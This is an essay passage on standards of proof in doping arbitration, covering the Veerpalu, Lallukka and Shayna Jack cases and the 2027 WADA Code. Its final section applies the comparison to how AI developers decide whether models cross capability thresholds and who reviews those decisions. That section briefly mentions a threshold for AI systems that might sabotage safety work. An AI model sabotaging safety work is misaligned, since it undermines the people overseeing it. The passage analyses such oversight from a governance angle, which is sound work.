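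There are two reasons to doubt this result. First, FIS had to prove a violation to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, not a specificity of 99.99%. Veerpalu's ratios might still have been strong evidence if the true specificity was 99.9%. Second, the panel acquitted him because it could not "reasonably" exclude innocence, which sounds like the criminal standard. In the panel's defence, the guidelines required all four results to exceed the limits, and FIS had relied on those limits. Three lawyers could hardly work out better limits from data that FIS had not fully explained.

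### Lallukka

Diathesopoulou writes in *From Veerpalu to Lalluka* that, after *Veerpalu*, laboratories stopped reporting positive results for synthetic growth hormone until new studies were complete. WADA commissioned two independent teams of statisticians, at McGill University in Montreal and Descartes University in Paris. They analysed 21,943 samples from 2009 to 2013, including 10,155 men's samples for Kit 1 and 5,092 for Kit 2.

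They also disclosed that they had excluded the results of nine athletes who had admitted using the hormone or accepted a sanction without contesting the result. They kept other suspicious values, including those of three men with pending appeals. Some of these probably came from users, but including them would tend to raise the limits and so favour athletes. A journal accepted the teams' joint paper after peer review, and in June 2014 WADA published revised limits. The men's limit stayed at 1.81 for Kit 1 and rose from 1.68 to 1.87 for Kit 2.

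So the *Veerpalu* panel had been right to worry about Kit 2 in particular. But all four of Veerpalu's results were also above the revised limits, even if the lowest was 1.96 rather than 2.00, which the panel had not decided. His acquittal was defensible on the evidence that FIS produced, but the 2014 evidence might well have led to a different result.

WADA used that evidence against Juha Lallukka, a Finnish cross-country skier who had tested positive in September 2011. He had asked the Finnish agency's disciplinary board to wait for the *Veerpalu* award, and in June 2013 the board cleared him because the limits were unreliable. A Finnish appeal board agreed in December. It had McGill's initial study by then, but no other scientists had examined that work and WADA had not yet settled the new limits.

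In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), the panel found a violation and banned Lallukka for two years, less the time he had already served. It said its job was to decide whether the experts had reasoned soundly from the facts, not to repeat their work. The joint paper answered the objections in *Veerpalu*, and the panel saw no reason to call it unreliable.

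Lallukka quoted some comments from the McGill study but did not show how the problems they raised could have caused a false positive. He said there must be a physiological or scientific explanation for his results, but offered no evidence that exercise, altitude or his own biology had affected them.

His ratios were also much higher than the limits. The panel compared them with those of Patrik Sinkewitz, a German cyclist whom CAS had found guilty in February 2014, before WADA revised the limits:

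| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men's limit, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Men's limit, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Sinkewitz, A sample | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Sinkewitz, B sample | 3.16 | 2.34 |
| Lallukka, A sample | 3.74 | 2.82 |
| Lallukka, B sample | 3.44 | 2.65 |

In *Sinkewitz*, CAS said that Veerpalu had been a borderline case and Sinkewitz was not. The distinction is only partly convincing, because Veerpalu's A sample had higher ratios than Sinkewitz's on both kits. The *Sinkewitz* panel also compared Veerpalu's Kit 2 ratio of 2.00 with 1.81, the limit for Kit 1, according to the passage as quoted in the *Lallukka* award.

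The general idea is sound, though. If a limit may be 10% too low, a ratio 5% above it proves little, but a ratio 50% above it is still abnormal. Lallukka's lowest ratio on Kit 2 was 58% above the old limit and 42% above the new one. Veerpalu's was 19% above the old limit and 7% above the new one.

Lallukka objected that WADA was applying 2014 limits to a 2011 sample. The panel replied that the limits are evidence of whether doping occurred, not rules that define it, so the ban on retroactive rules did not apply. A criminal court can likewise use a forensic method invented after the crime. Lallukka's ratios exceeded both sets of limits, so the objection made no practical difference. But the panel let him keep the results he achieved while free to compete, partly because WADA could not answer *Veerpalu* with documents until June 2014.

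In a presentation on WADA's laboratory standard, Barroso explains that laboratories must apply a newly approved technical document before its official start date if that would benefit the athlete, for example by raising a decision limit.

Diathesopoulou regards *Sinkewitz* and *Lallukka* as a partial retreat from the demand in *Veerpalu* for transparent science. If the limits are only evidence, a panel could rely on experts to find a violation even when a ratio is borderline or below the limit. This objection is serious for *Sinkewitz*, where the panel accepted the experts' view that the ratios were clearly abnormal, whatever the right limits might be. It is weaker against *Lallukka*, because WADA had done the larger study that was missing in *Veerpalu*.

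The *Lallukka* award has another weakness. In one passage the panel says that the athlete had to prove to its "comfortable satisfaction" that his ratios had an innocent cause. Athletes usually have to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities, which is a lower standard. Lallukka had no evidence on the point, so he would have lost on it under either standard, but another athlete might meet the lower standard and fail the higher one.

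### One in 10,000

A test's specificity is the proportion of clean athletes who test negative. The panel needs to know the proportion of positive results that come from clean athletes, which also depends on how many athletes use the drug and how many of those users the test catches. So even if a test has a specificity of 99.99%, an athlete who tests positive is not necessarily 99.99% likely to have doped.

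Suppose laboratories test 10,000 athletes, and the test catches one user in five. The table shows how many of the positive results would come from clean athletes if the false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, as WADA intended, or 1 in 1,000:

| Athletes who use the drug | Users who test positive | Share of positives from clean athletes, at 1 in 10,000 | Share at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 0.4% | 4% |
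| 1% | 20 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 33% | 83% |

In the bottom row there are only ten users, and the test catches two of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it also produces about one false positive, so one positive result in three comes from a clean athlete. If comfortable satisfaction means about 80%, a positive result alone would not meet the standard, even though the test is working as intended.

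In *Veerpalu*, FIS said that more than 10,000 tests had produced 12 positive results. If the false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, about one of those 12 would come from a clean athlete, compared with about ten if the rate were 1 in 1,000.

FIS argued that at least eight of the 12 positive results were probably correct. Four of those athletes had admitted using the hormone, one had medical permission to use it, and three had accepted the result without protest or appeal. Veerpalu replied that athletes might confess to get a shorter ban or lack the means to fight. But if FIS was right about the eight, at most four results were false, which would be surprisingly few if the false positive rate were as high as 1 in 1,000. This was some evidence that the limits were not badly wrong, but the panel did not discuss it in its findings on the limits.

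The proportions in the table are averages over all positive results. A ratio far above the limit is stronger evidence than one just above it, because a clean athlete is even less likely to have it. But two kits and two samples do not provide four independent pieces of evidence, because the A and B samples come from the same blood collection. Testing both helps to catch a laboratory error, but if a clean athlete has a naturally unusual ratio, all four results may be high for that reason.

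### The presumption of scientific validity

*Veerpalu* also led WADA to change the burden of proof. The 2015 Code introduced a presumption that a test method or decision limit is scientifically valid. As Diathesopoulou quotes it, the presumption applied to methods and limits that WADA had approved after consulting the relevant scientific community and that had been peer reviewed.

In the 2027 edition, Article 3.2.1 has "or" where the 2015 text had "and", so WADA can now rely on the presumption if it approved a limit after consultation, even if nobody has peer-reviewed the limit. The article doesn't specify how many scientists WADA must consult, or whether they have to agree. The 2010 growth hormone limits might therefore qualify today, although the *Veerpalu* panel criticised them partly because it had no evidence of peer review.

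An athlete who wants to challenge a method or limit must first notify WADA and explain the basis of the challenge. WADA then has ten days from receiving the notice and the case file to join the case as a party, offer its views without becoming a party, or provide evidence. In a CAS case, the panel must appoint a scientific expert to assist it if WADA asks for one.

The athlete can argue that the presumption of scientific validity does not apply, because WADA did not consult scientists and there was no peer review. Otherwise, the athlete has to prove on the balance of probabilities that the method or limit is not scientifically valid, and a panel that is unsure must accept it. In *Veerpalu*, by contrast, FIS lost because it had not proved that the limits were right.

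How much Veerpalu would have had to prove under this rule depends on what "scientifically valid" means. If poor methods are enough to make a limit invalid, he could have pointed to the 48 men and the change of curve. If he had to show that a sound study would have produced a higher limit, he would have needed data he did not have. Even proof that the Kit 2 limit should have been 1.87 would not have helped him, because all his Kit 2 results were above that.

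For some drugs, WADA also sets a minimum reporting level and may tell laboratories not to report positive results below it. Athletes cannot challenge WADA's choice of that level. They also cannot defend themselves by arguing that the exact concentration might have been below it, because the laboratory only has to estimate the concentration.

There is a good case for some presumption. Without one, every panel might have to re-examine the same test, and athletes with similar results could get different decisions depending on how well a federation's lawyers explained the statistics. But challengers may have trouble getting the information they need. The *Veerpalu* panel accepted that WADA could keep some of the data behind the test confidential to prevent reverse-engineering. Diathesopoulou doubts that athletes without WADA's laboratories and resources could prove that growth hormone limits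 are unreliable.

An athlete can also accept the limit and claim to be the rare clean person who exceeds it. The presumption does not rule this out, since a valid limit with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 will still catch some clean athletes. But the athlete needs evidence about their own body, such as repeated tests showing that the ratio is always high. Lallukka's Kit 1 ratio was 1.86 in an August 2012 retest, about half its level the previous September, and he had no explanation for the difference.

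## Is the standard fair to athletes?

Under the comfortable satisfaction standard, an athlete can lose her career on evidence that would not convict her in a criminal court. Some sports lawyers think doping panels should apply the criminal standard, as athletics did until 2004.

### The case for proof beyond reasonable doubt

The argument starts with what the athlete stands to lose. The usual ban for a steroid is four years, a large part of most sporting careers, and the damage to the athlete's reputation can last longer. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater banned for two years over abnormal blood values. According to Rigozzi, in *Sports Arbitration and the European Convention of Human Rights*, the court accepted that her right to carry on her occupation was at stake, and said that doping sanctions stigmatise athletes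 and affect their professional honour.

Doping rules are technically a matter of contract, but they resemble criminal law. In *The Competing Justices of Clean Sport*, Lambert (2010) reports the legal commentator Ryan Connolly's argument that an athlete who loses is called "guilty", not "in breach", and that the suspension counts as punishment. A company that breaks a contract normally pays for the loss it caused, but a four-year ban compensates nobody. Another commentator, Straubel, concluded that athletes should have more of criminal defendants' protections, including proof beyond reasonable doubt.

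Athletes also cannot negotiate the terms of arbitration. The European Court observed that Pechstein could either accept arbitration at CAS or stop earning her living from professional skating. If she could have negotiated, she might have asked for a stricter standard of proof.

Finally, critics say that "comfortable satisfaction" is too vague to protect anyone. Dambergs, in *Pierādīšanas standarts Sporta šķīrējtiesas lietās par antidopinga noteikumu pārkāpumiem un publiskā kārtība*, complains that it depends on the subjective view of whoever decides the case. After the Sochi Olympics, a disciplinary panel of the international luge federation heard the cases of two Russian athletes, based on what Dambergs describes as the same circumstantial evidence that the IOC had used against the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov. The panel imposed no sanction. It reasoned that a possible lifetime exclusion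 from the Olympics called for an especially high degree of conviction, and it was not convinced to that degree.

### How defenders answer

Defenders of the standard reply that sporting discipline is not criminal punishment. Jean-Paul Costa, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights, made this case in a 2013 opinion for WADA, which Dambergs summarises. He argued that a doping sanction does not lead to prosecution or prison, and that it applies only to athletes and the people who work with them, who have clearly agreed to the rules.

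The point about prison is good. The point about agreement is weaker than it was in 2013, because the European Court has since called CAS arbitration compulsory for athletes like Pechstein. In any case, Costa's reasons show only that sports bodies are free to use a lower standard than the criminal courts, not that a lower standard is fair.

A second defence is that sports bodies can't search homes or force witnesses to testify. Dambergs, a vice-president of the international bobsleigh federation writing in a personal capacity, thinks the criminal standard would make it almost impossible to prove doping that a state had organised. That may well be right, but the difficulty of getting evidence doesn't make an athlete more likely to be guilty, and if it were enough to justify lowering the standard, it would justify almost any standard. WADA has a better remedy in Article 3.2.5 of the Code, which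 lets a panel draw an adverse inference when an athlete refuses a timely request to attend the hearing and answer questions.

The best defence of the standard is that it protects the other competitors. In *USA Shooting*, an early CAS award, the panel warned against repairing an accidental unfairness to one athlete by creating "an intentional unfairness to the whole body of other competitors". Lambert quotes this to defend strict liability, the rule that a positive test is a violation whatever the athlete intended, but the same reasoning applies to the standard of proof. An athlete who doped and is wrongly cleared may keep a medal or a place in a final that should have gone to someone else.

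Suppose comfortable satisfaction requires an 80% probability of doping and the criminal standard requires 90%. In 100 cases that fall between the two, with an average probability of 85%, about 85 athletes doped and 15 did not. All 100 would be banned under the lower standard and cleared under the higher one. Raising the standard would therefore clear nearly six dopers for each innocent athlete it spared. Anyone who accepts the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer should prefer the criminal standard, but someone who thinks a false finding is only three or four times as bad as a missed violation should prefer comfortable satisfaction.

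So the disagreement is partly about values, and better evidence would not settle it. The complaint about vagueness is easier to answer, because "beyond reasonable doubt" is vague too, as the judges' varied answers in *Fatico* showed. Dambergs proposes telling panels to weigh evidence according to logic, science and principles of justice. That would probably not help much, since arbitrators who disagree about a case usually all believe they are being logical. Publishing a range of probabilities for the standard would reduce the vagueness more.

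The case for the criminal standard is strongest when an organisation relies on circumstantial evidence, as WADA did against the Essendon footballers. Adopting that standard would make little difference after an ordinary positive test for a steroid, because the organisation doesn't have to prove that the athlete doped intentionally, which is the fact that matters most to the athlete's reputation.

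### Who has to prove intention?

Under WADA's rules, the default ban for a steroid is four years. The athlete can reduce it to two by proving how the drug entered her body and that the violation was not intentional. A violation counts as intentional if she knew she was breaking the rules. It also counts if she knew there was a significant risk of breaking them and "manifestly disregarded" it, which lawyers usually call recklessness.

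If the panel thinks it equally likely that an athlete doped deliberately and that someone contaminated her food, she has failed to prove her case. She normally gets a four-year ban, the same as a deliberate cheat, although nobody has shown that she is one. With a specified substance, the same uncertainty would work in her favour.

When athletes bear the burden of proof, they usually have to meet only the balance of probabilities, which is a lower standard than comfortable satisfaction. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Swimming Australia, Sport Integrity Australia & Shayna Jack* (2021) explains that the lower standard is enough because the panel is reducing the consequences of a violation rather than imposing discipline.

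A sensible reason for putting the burden of proof on the athlete is that she knows what she ate and which supplements she took, while the organisation may have only a urine sample. If the organisation had to prove intention, a doper could make that difficult by saying nothing.

But this reasoning fails for an athlete who is the victim of contamination, because she may know no more than the organisation does about where the drug came from. A doper knows the source and can prepare a false explanation. The *Jack* panel gave the example of an athlete who tests positive for a drug, adds it to a container of harmless supplements, has the contents analysed and acts surprised at the result. A rule that rewards athletes for identifying a source will therefore help some liars and fail some honest athletes.

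### The narrowest of corridors

CAS panels dealt with this problem by not making proof of the source an absolute requirement. In *Villanueva*, a Peruvian swimmer blamed horse meat that a seller had passed off as beef. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Assessing Threshold for Doping Violation in Sports*, the panel said "a narrow corridor" remained open to athletes who could not identify a source, but it found his theory inconclusive and upheld the four-year ban. In *Abdelrahman*, a later panel called it "the narrowest of corridors" and also ruled against the athlete.

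Some athletes later won their cases. The American Jarrion Lawson tested positive for trenbolone, a steroid that farmers use to make cattle grow, after eating beef in a restaurant. The first panel to hear his case thought the beef was a possible but not a probable explanation. In 2020 CAS cleared him of any fault, saying that it would be unfair to reject his explanation even if its scientific likelihood was below 50%. Jonathan Taylor, who had just finished three years as chairman of WADA's compliance review committee, wrote that the decision had opened the floodgates.

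That remark is hard to reconcile with the balance of probabilities if the panel meant that the explanation was still less than 50% likely after all the evidence. A more generous reading is that the scientific evidence alone left the likelihood below 50%, and Lawson's other evidence raised it above 50%. The panel did rely on that other evidence, including his clean record and hair tests.

In *Jamnicky*, a Canadian triathlete had tested positive for another steroid, clostebol. The parties argued mainly over two explanations, contaminated meat and a contaminated product, which the Canadian anti-doping body's own expert called "equally extremely unlikely". CAS rejected the product explanation, accepted the meat explanation and imposed no ban. An improbable explanation can be the most probable one available, but a panel can conclude that only after considering all the others, and the most obvious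 alternative is usually deliberate doping. The Canadian body had conceded from the outset that Jamnicky had not doped deliberately or recklessly, so her case is a poor model for cases where that is disputed.

The panel in *Iannone* called *Lawson* and *Jamnicky* outliers and insisted on concrete evidence. Iannone argued that four things were each more likely than not: that he ate a certain kind of meat, that it came from a particular supplier, that it was contaminated, and that the countries where he ate it had a problem with steroids in livestock. If the four were independent and each 60% likely, the chance that all were true would be only about 13%. The same calculation applies to any case that relies on a chain of inferences, whether the athlete's or the accusing organisation's.

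### Shayna Jack

Shayna Jack, an Australian relay swimmer, gave a urine sample at a training camp in Cairns on 26 June 2019. It contained traces of Ligandrol, an anabolic drug popular with bodybuilders. She said she had never heard of the drug, and she never found out how it had entered her body.

The first arbitrator to hear her appeal cut her four-year ban to two, mainly because he believed her. He said she was one of the most impressive witnesses he had seen in 40 years as an advocate. WADA and Sport Integrity Australia appealed, arguing that she had won almost entirely on her credibility.

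The three arbitrators who heard the second appeal agreed that this was not good enough. Guilty athletes also protest their innocence, and some do so convincingly. In their award, the arbitrators gave the example of the cyclist Floyd Landis, who lost his 2006 Tour de France title and collected nearly half a million dollars from supporters to fight the case. He told CAS that his religious background would make him too ashamed to lie, but in 2010 he admitted to years of doping. An innocent athlete may be unconvincing because they are young, nervous or angry, or because they have to speak through an interpreter.

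But the arbitrators reached the same result through different reasoning. They said that the less certain the source of the drug is, the more implausible deliberate or reckless doping has to be. They found it quite implausible in Jack's case. An expert for the prosecution considered the amount too small to improve strength, speed or recovery, and a hair test that cost her 6,000 Australian dollars showed no long-term use. Her sprint times had stayed steady when the drug should have improved them, and she had lost a little muscle. She already had a place in two national relay teams and a realistic chance of an Olympic medal.

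Her case had gaps. She had not asked her partner to testify, although they lived together and used the same supplements. By the end, her main theory was that she had picked up the drug at a public gym or pool, which she could not verify. The panel called its decision a "close call", and only a majority accepted that she had not been reckless. Her ban stayed at two years, but she missed the Tokyo Olympics.

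The panel recognised that both explanations were improbable in themselves, so their relative likelihood mattered. Suppose, using invented figures, that one swimmer in 5,000 picks up such a trace by accident, while only one in 10,000 with Jack's record and prospects would take the drug deliberately or recklessly and leave the same trace. The innocent explanation is then twice as likely, which makes it about 67% likely. This is enough on the balance of probabilities but not for a panel that wants to be 80% sure.

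### What changes in 2027

From 1 January 2027, an athlete in Jack's position will have to meet the higher standard. Article 10.2.1.3 applies when an athlete commits a violation involving a non-specified drug, such as a steroid, and can't establish how it entered her body. In exceptional cases, the panel may reduce the ban from four years to two if she establishes "to the comfortable satisfaction" of the decision-makers that, "based on reliable scientific evidence", the violation was not compatible with intentional use. She can't then get a further reduction by arguing that she was not at fault.

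WADA's comment on the article gives two examples of evidence that could be good enough. One is a non-therapeutic amount of the drug together with a metabolic profile that indicates very recent use. The other is earlier or later samples confirming that the trace was not left over from a larger dose.

The *Jack* panel cited a case that resembles the second example, that of the cyclist Alberto Contador, who tested negative the day before and the day after his positive test. Jack's samples would have helped her much less, because her previous test was on 27 May, 30 days before the positive one, and Ligandrol remains detectable for about 21 days. She could have taken a larger dose in early June and had only a trace left by 26 June.

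Much of the other evidence that persuaded the majority would no longer be sufficient:

| Evidence in Jack's favour | Treatment under the 2027 comment |
|---|---|
| A very low concentration of the drug | Can help, but the example also requires a metabolic profile showing very recent use |
| A hair test showing no long-term use | Unlikely to be reliable evidence against intentional doping |
| A history of negative tests | Not sufficient |
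| Steady results and no added muscle | Not sufficient |
| No apparent reason to dope | Not sufficient |
| Her own testimony and her coaches' | Not sufficient |

A panel may still consider non-scientific evidence, but only alongside reliable scientific evidence. Jack would probably have lost under this rule, unless a laboratory could have shown that she had taken in the drug very recently.

*The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a 2025 guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the new scheme as clearer and more flexible. That description is fair for athletes who can identify the source of the drug. An athlete who can't disprove intention but can show that she took the drug for reasons unrelated to sport now gets three years instead of four. WADA has also widened the rule on contaminated products, which can now cover food, drink, shared facilities and contact with another person.

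The 2027 Code states more clearly that athletes can prove a violation was unintentional without identifying the source of the substance. A comment in the 2021 edition called success without a source "highly unlikely" but did not say what evidence might be enough. According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, the first draft of the new Code would have banned athletes who succeeded this way for three years, but the final text restored the two-year ban.

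But Jack received two years under the old rule, which required proof only on the balance of probabilities. The new rule makes athletes prove more for the same reduction. Strangely, if comfortable satisfaction means 80%, a panel that thinks an athlete is 75% likely to be innocent of intentional doping must still ban her for four years. Under the error-cost formula, an 80% threshold treats an undeserved reduction as four times as bad as an undeserved four-year ban.

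WADA could reply that the athlete is not wholly innocent, because the drug was in her body, and that panels had become too easily impressed by charming witnesses. This reply has some merit. A metabolic profile doesn't depend on how well the athlete speaks, so the change should reduce a kind of unfairness that worried the *Jack* panel. But it also puts athletes with less money at a disadvantage, because laboratory work and expert witnesses cost money. Sometimes the necessary science doesn't exist either. The first arbitrator in Jack's case noted that there was hardly any research on what dose of Ligandrol would improve a woman's performance.

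The Code's definition of "intentional" also creates a difficulty because it includes recklessness, which a laboratory usually can't detect. A trace from a dubious supplement that an athlete took without checking looks the same as a trace from one she had checked carefully. If panels apply the definition strictly, hardly anyone could satisfy the article on scientific evidence alone. The examples in the comment suggest that WADA was thinking mainly of deliberate doping, but panels will have to decide how strictly to apply the definition.

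WADA could have required scientific evidence, which deals with persuasive liars, without raising the standard of proof above the balance of probabilities. Wolters Kluwer's article, written after Jack's first hearing, called for an amendment requiring concrete evidence but did not ask for a higher standard of proof.

### What the courts have said

Athletes who lose at CAS can ask the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, to set the award aside. The court can do so only on narrow grounds, for example if the panel was not properly independent, denied a party the right to be heard or made an award that offends public policy. It does not re-examine the facts, so it will not decide whether the panel should have been comfortably satisfied.

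In its 2009 *Pechstein* award, CAS noted that several earlier awards had survived challenges in which athletes argued that doping cases were really criminal. According to Dambergs, the Swiss position rests on the same private-law argument that CAS used in the swimming cases of the 1990s. The standard is therefore safe in Switzerland for now. But the Swiss court asks whether an award is tolerable, which is an easier test to meet than fairness.

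A Russian court took the opposite view. Zubkov, who had won two gold medals in Sochi, asked the Moscow City Court to consider whether Russia should recognise the CAS award against him. The New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, allows national courts to refuse to recognise an award that conflicts with their country's public policy. In November 2018 the Moscow court refused on that ground. According to Dambergs, it held that the presumption of innocence is part of Russian public policy, that any doubt must benefit the accused, and that CAS had found Zubkov guilty on the basis of assumptions. The Russian Olympic Committee appealed, but a higher court upheld the decision in January 2019.

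The ruling is not public, so its reasoning is hard to assess. On Dambergs's account, the court gave the evidence too little weight. CAS had relied on laboratory findings from Zubkov's own samples, and an inference from a measurement is more than an assumption. The refusal applied only in Russia and did not set the award aside. But Dambergs notes that other countries in the convention also treat the presumption of innocence as part of public policy, so a court elsewhere could in principle reason the same way. He doubts that rewriting Article 3.1 would have changed the result in Moscow.

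The European Court of Human Rights has considered the fairness of sports arbitration several times without deciding whether this standard of proof is fair. In *Pechstein*, it held that compulsory sports arbitration must provide the guarantees of a fair hearing under Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights. It rejected Pechstein's claim that CAS lacked independence, but found that she should have had a public hearing. CAS then changed its rules to let individuals request one in disciplinary cases, but neither the ruling nor the rule change affected the standard of proof.

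In *Bakker* (2019), the court rejected a complaint about the Swiss tribunal's narrow review, because the athlete could have the facts and the law fully reconsidered at CAS. The court's Grand Chamber was stricter in July 2025, in a case that the runner Caster Semenya brought over eligibility rules for women's events. It held that the Swiss review had not been rigorous enough, given that she had no choice but to go to CAS. The case was not about doping or proof, but the ruling may encourage athletes to ask Swiss judges to examine more closely how panels reach their conclusions.

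Article 6(2) of the Convention gives the presumption of innocence to people charged with a criminal offence. The court decides for itself what counts as criminal, whatever a sport calls its proceedings. In *Platini* (2020), it held that a four-year ban from football was not a criminal penalty, because football's ethics code applied to a relatively small group of people with a special status. Rigozzi thinks this leaves open whether doping bans are criminal penalties, since they can be more severe and the Code applies to athletes all over the world.

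If the court did decide that doping charges were criminal in this sense, athletes' lawyers might find the four-year ban for steroids easier to challenge than Article 3.1. Article 3.1 at least puts the burden of proof on the accuser, while the rule on the four-year ban treats a violation as intentional until the athlete proves otherwise. From 2027, she will sometimes have to prove it to the same standard as the organisation that charged her.

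## What would show that an AI model crossed a capability threshold?

In anti-doping, WADA writes the rules, accredited laboratories do the testing, and an independent panel decides the case. In AI, a developer usually writes the capability threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed it, and there is not yet an equivalent of CAS to hear appeals.

A tribunal that did hear such cases would have to decide what the threshold means, what the model can do, and whether the developer knew. These questions need different evidence, and settling one may leave the others open. Everyone agreed that Korneev had taken bromantan, for instance, but he won his case because the IOC could not prove it was a stimulant.

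### Some current thresholds

Developers publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the evaluation group METR, which in 2025 found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published frameworks. Crossing a threshold usually requires stronger safeguards rather than a ban on the model, although nine of the twelve frameworks also had conditions for halting deployment.

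Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for the rare specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

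Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model has "High" capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model crosses the threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

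### What does the threshold mean?

The two cyber thresholds sound alike, but OpenAI's concerns what the model can do and Google DeepMind's concerns the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, a tribunal would need evidence about attackers, their targets and who can use the model, as well as test results.

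Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Their abilities are the same, but the harm each is likely to cause may differ.

Vague wording is a common problem in AI companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

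Anthropic's R&D threshold is more precise, but the company has had to revise it repeatedly. It requires "double the rate of progress", which could be read as researchers getting twice as much done. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. If the old pace was a 9-fold improvement a year, the doubled pace is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

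In July the company settled another ambiguity by specifying that overall AI progress must speed up. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but those tools kept it steady, that doesn't count, even though AI doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Montgomery and Gaines argued about which version of a rule applied to them, and a developer whose threshold changes twice in four months could do the same.

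Even with the July text, informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from another METR assessment that the company had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

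On 9 November the company released Mythos 5.2 and said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

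Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". A doping panel, by contrast, rules only on whether an athlete has already doped. Including forecasts in a safety policy makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is hard to dispute or confirm, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

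Even acceleration that has already happened is hard to measure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as about twice the earlier rate, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests on benchmark scores, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of those scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Even if a tribunal settled every argument about wording, it could still be unable to say whether the true figure was above or below two.

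### Who decides now?

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors' models already create.

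An outside review is required if a report covers models that cross the R&D threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review at other times. Anthropic's own finding about the threshold therefore helps determine whether outsiders must check its work. To its credit, the company gave METR access before it made that finding.

The reviewers can criticise a decision but can't overturn it. After an earlier report, in February 2026, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

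Other companies reveal less about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described a role like the Responsible Scaling Officer in detail.

Companies also avoid committing in advance to a particular test result. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed that finding. In anti-doping, WADA sets the equivalent figure, called a decision limit, before anyone gives a sample.

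### When a developer can't rule it out

For a time, starting in October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had the stronger safeguards known as ASL-3. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release a model with weaker safeguards, whereas Article 3.1 puts it on the accuser. According to gentic.news, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 although it wasn't sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

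Such a rule becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the R&D threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model, although the policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

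Anthropic's current policy uses more than one standard of proof. The company considers the R&D threshold met "if we determine" that it is, so an undecided case stays below it. Another threshold, for AI systems that might sabotage safety work, applies as soon as it is "plausible" that they could, which works much like a "cannot rule out" rule. The R&D threshold combines the two approaches, since the company must observe or expect the doubling, but it only has to be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of it.

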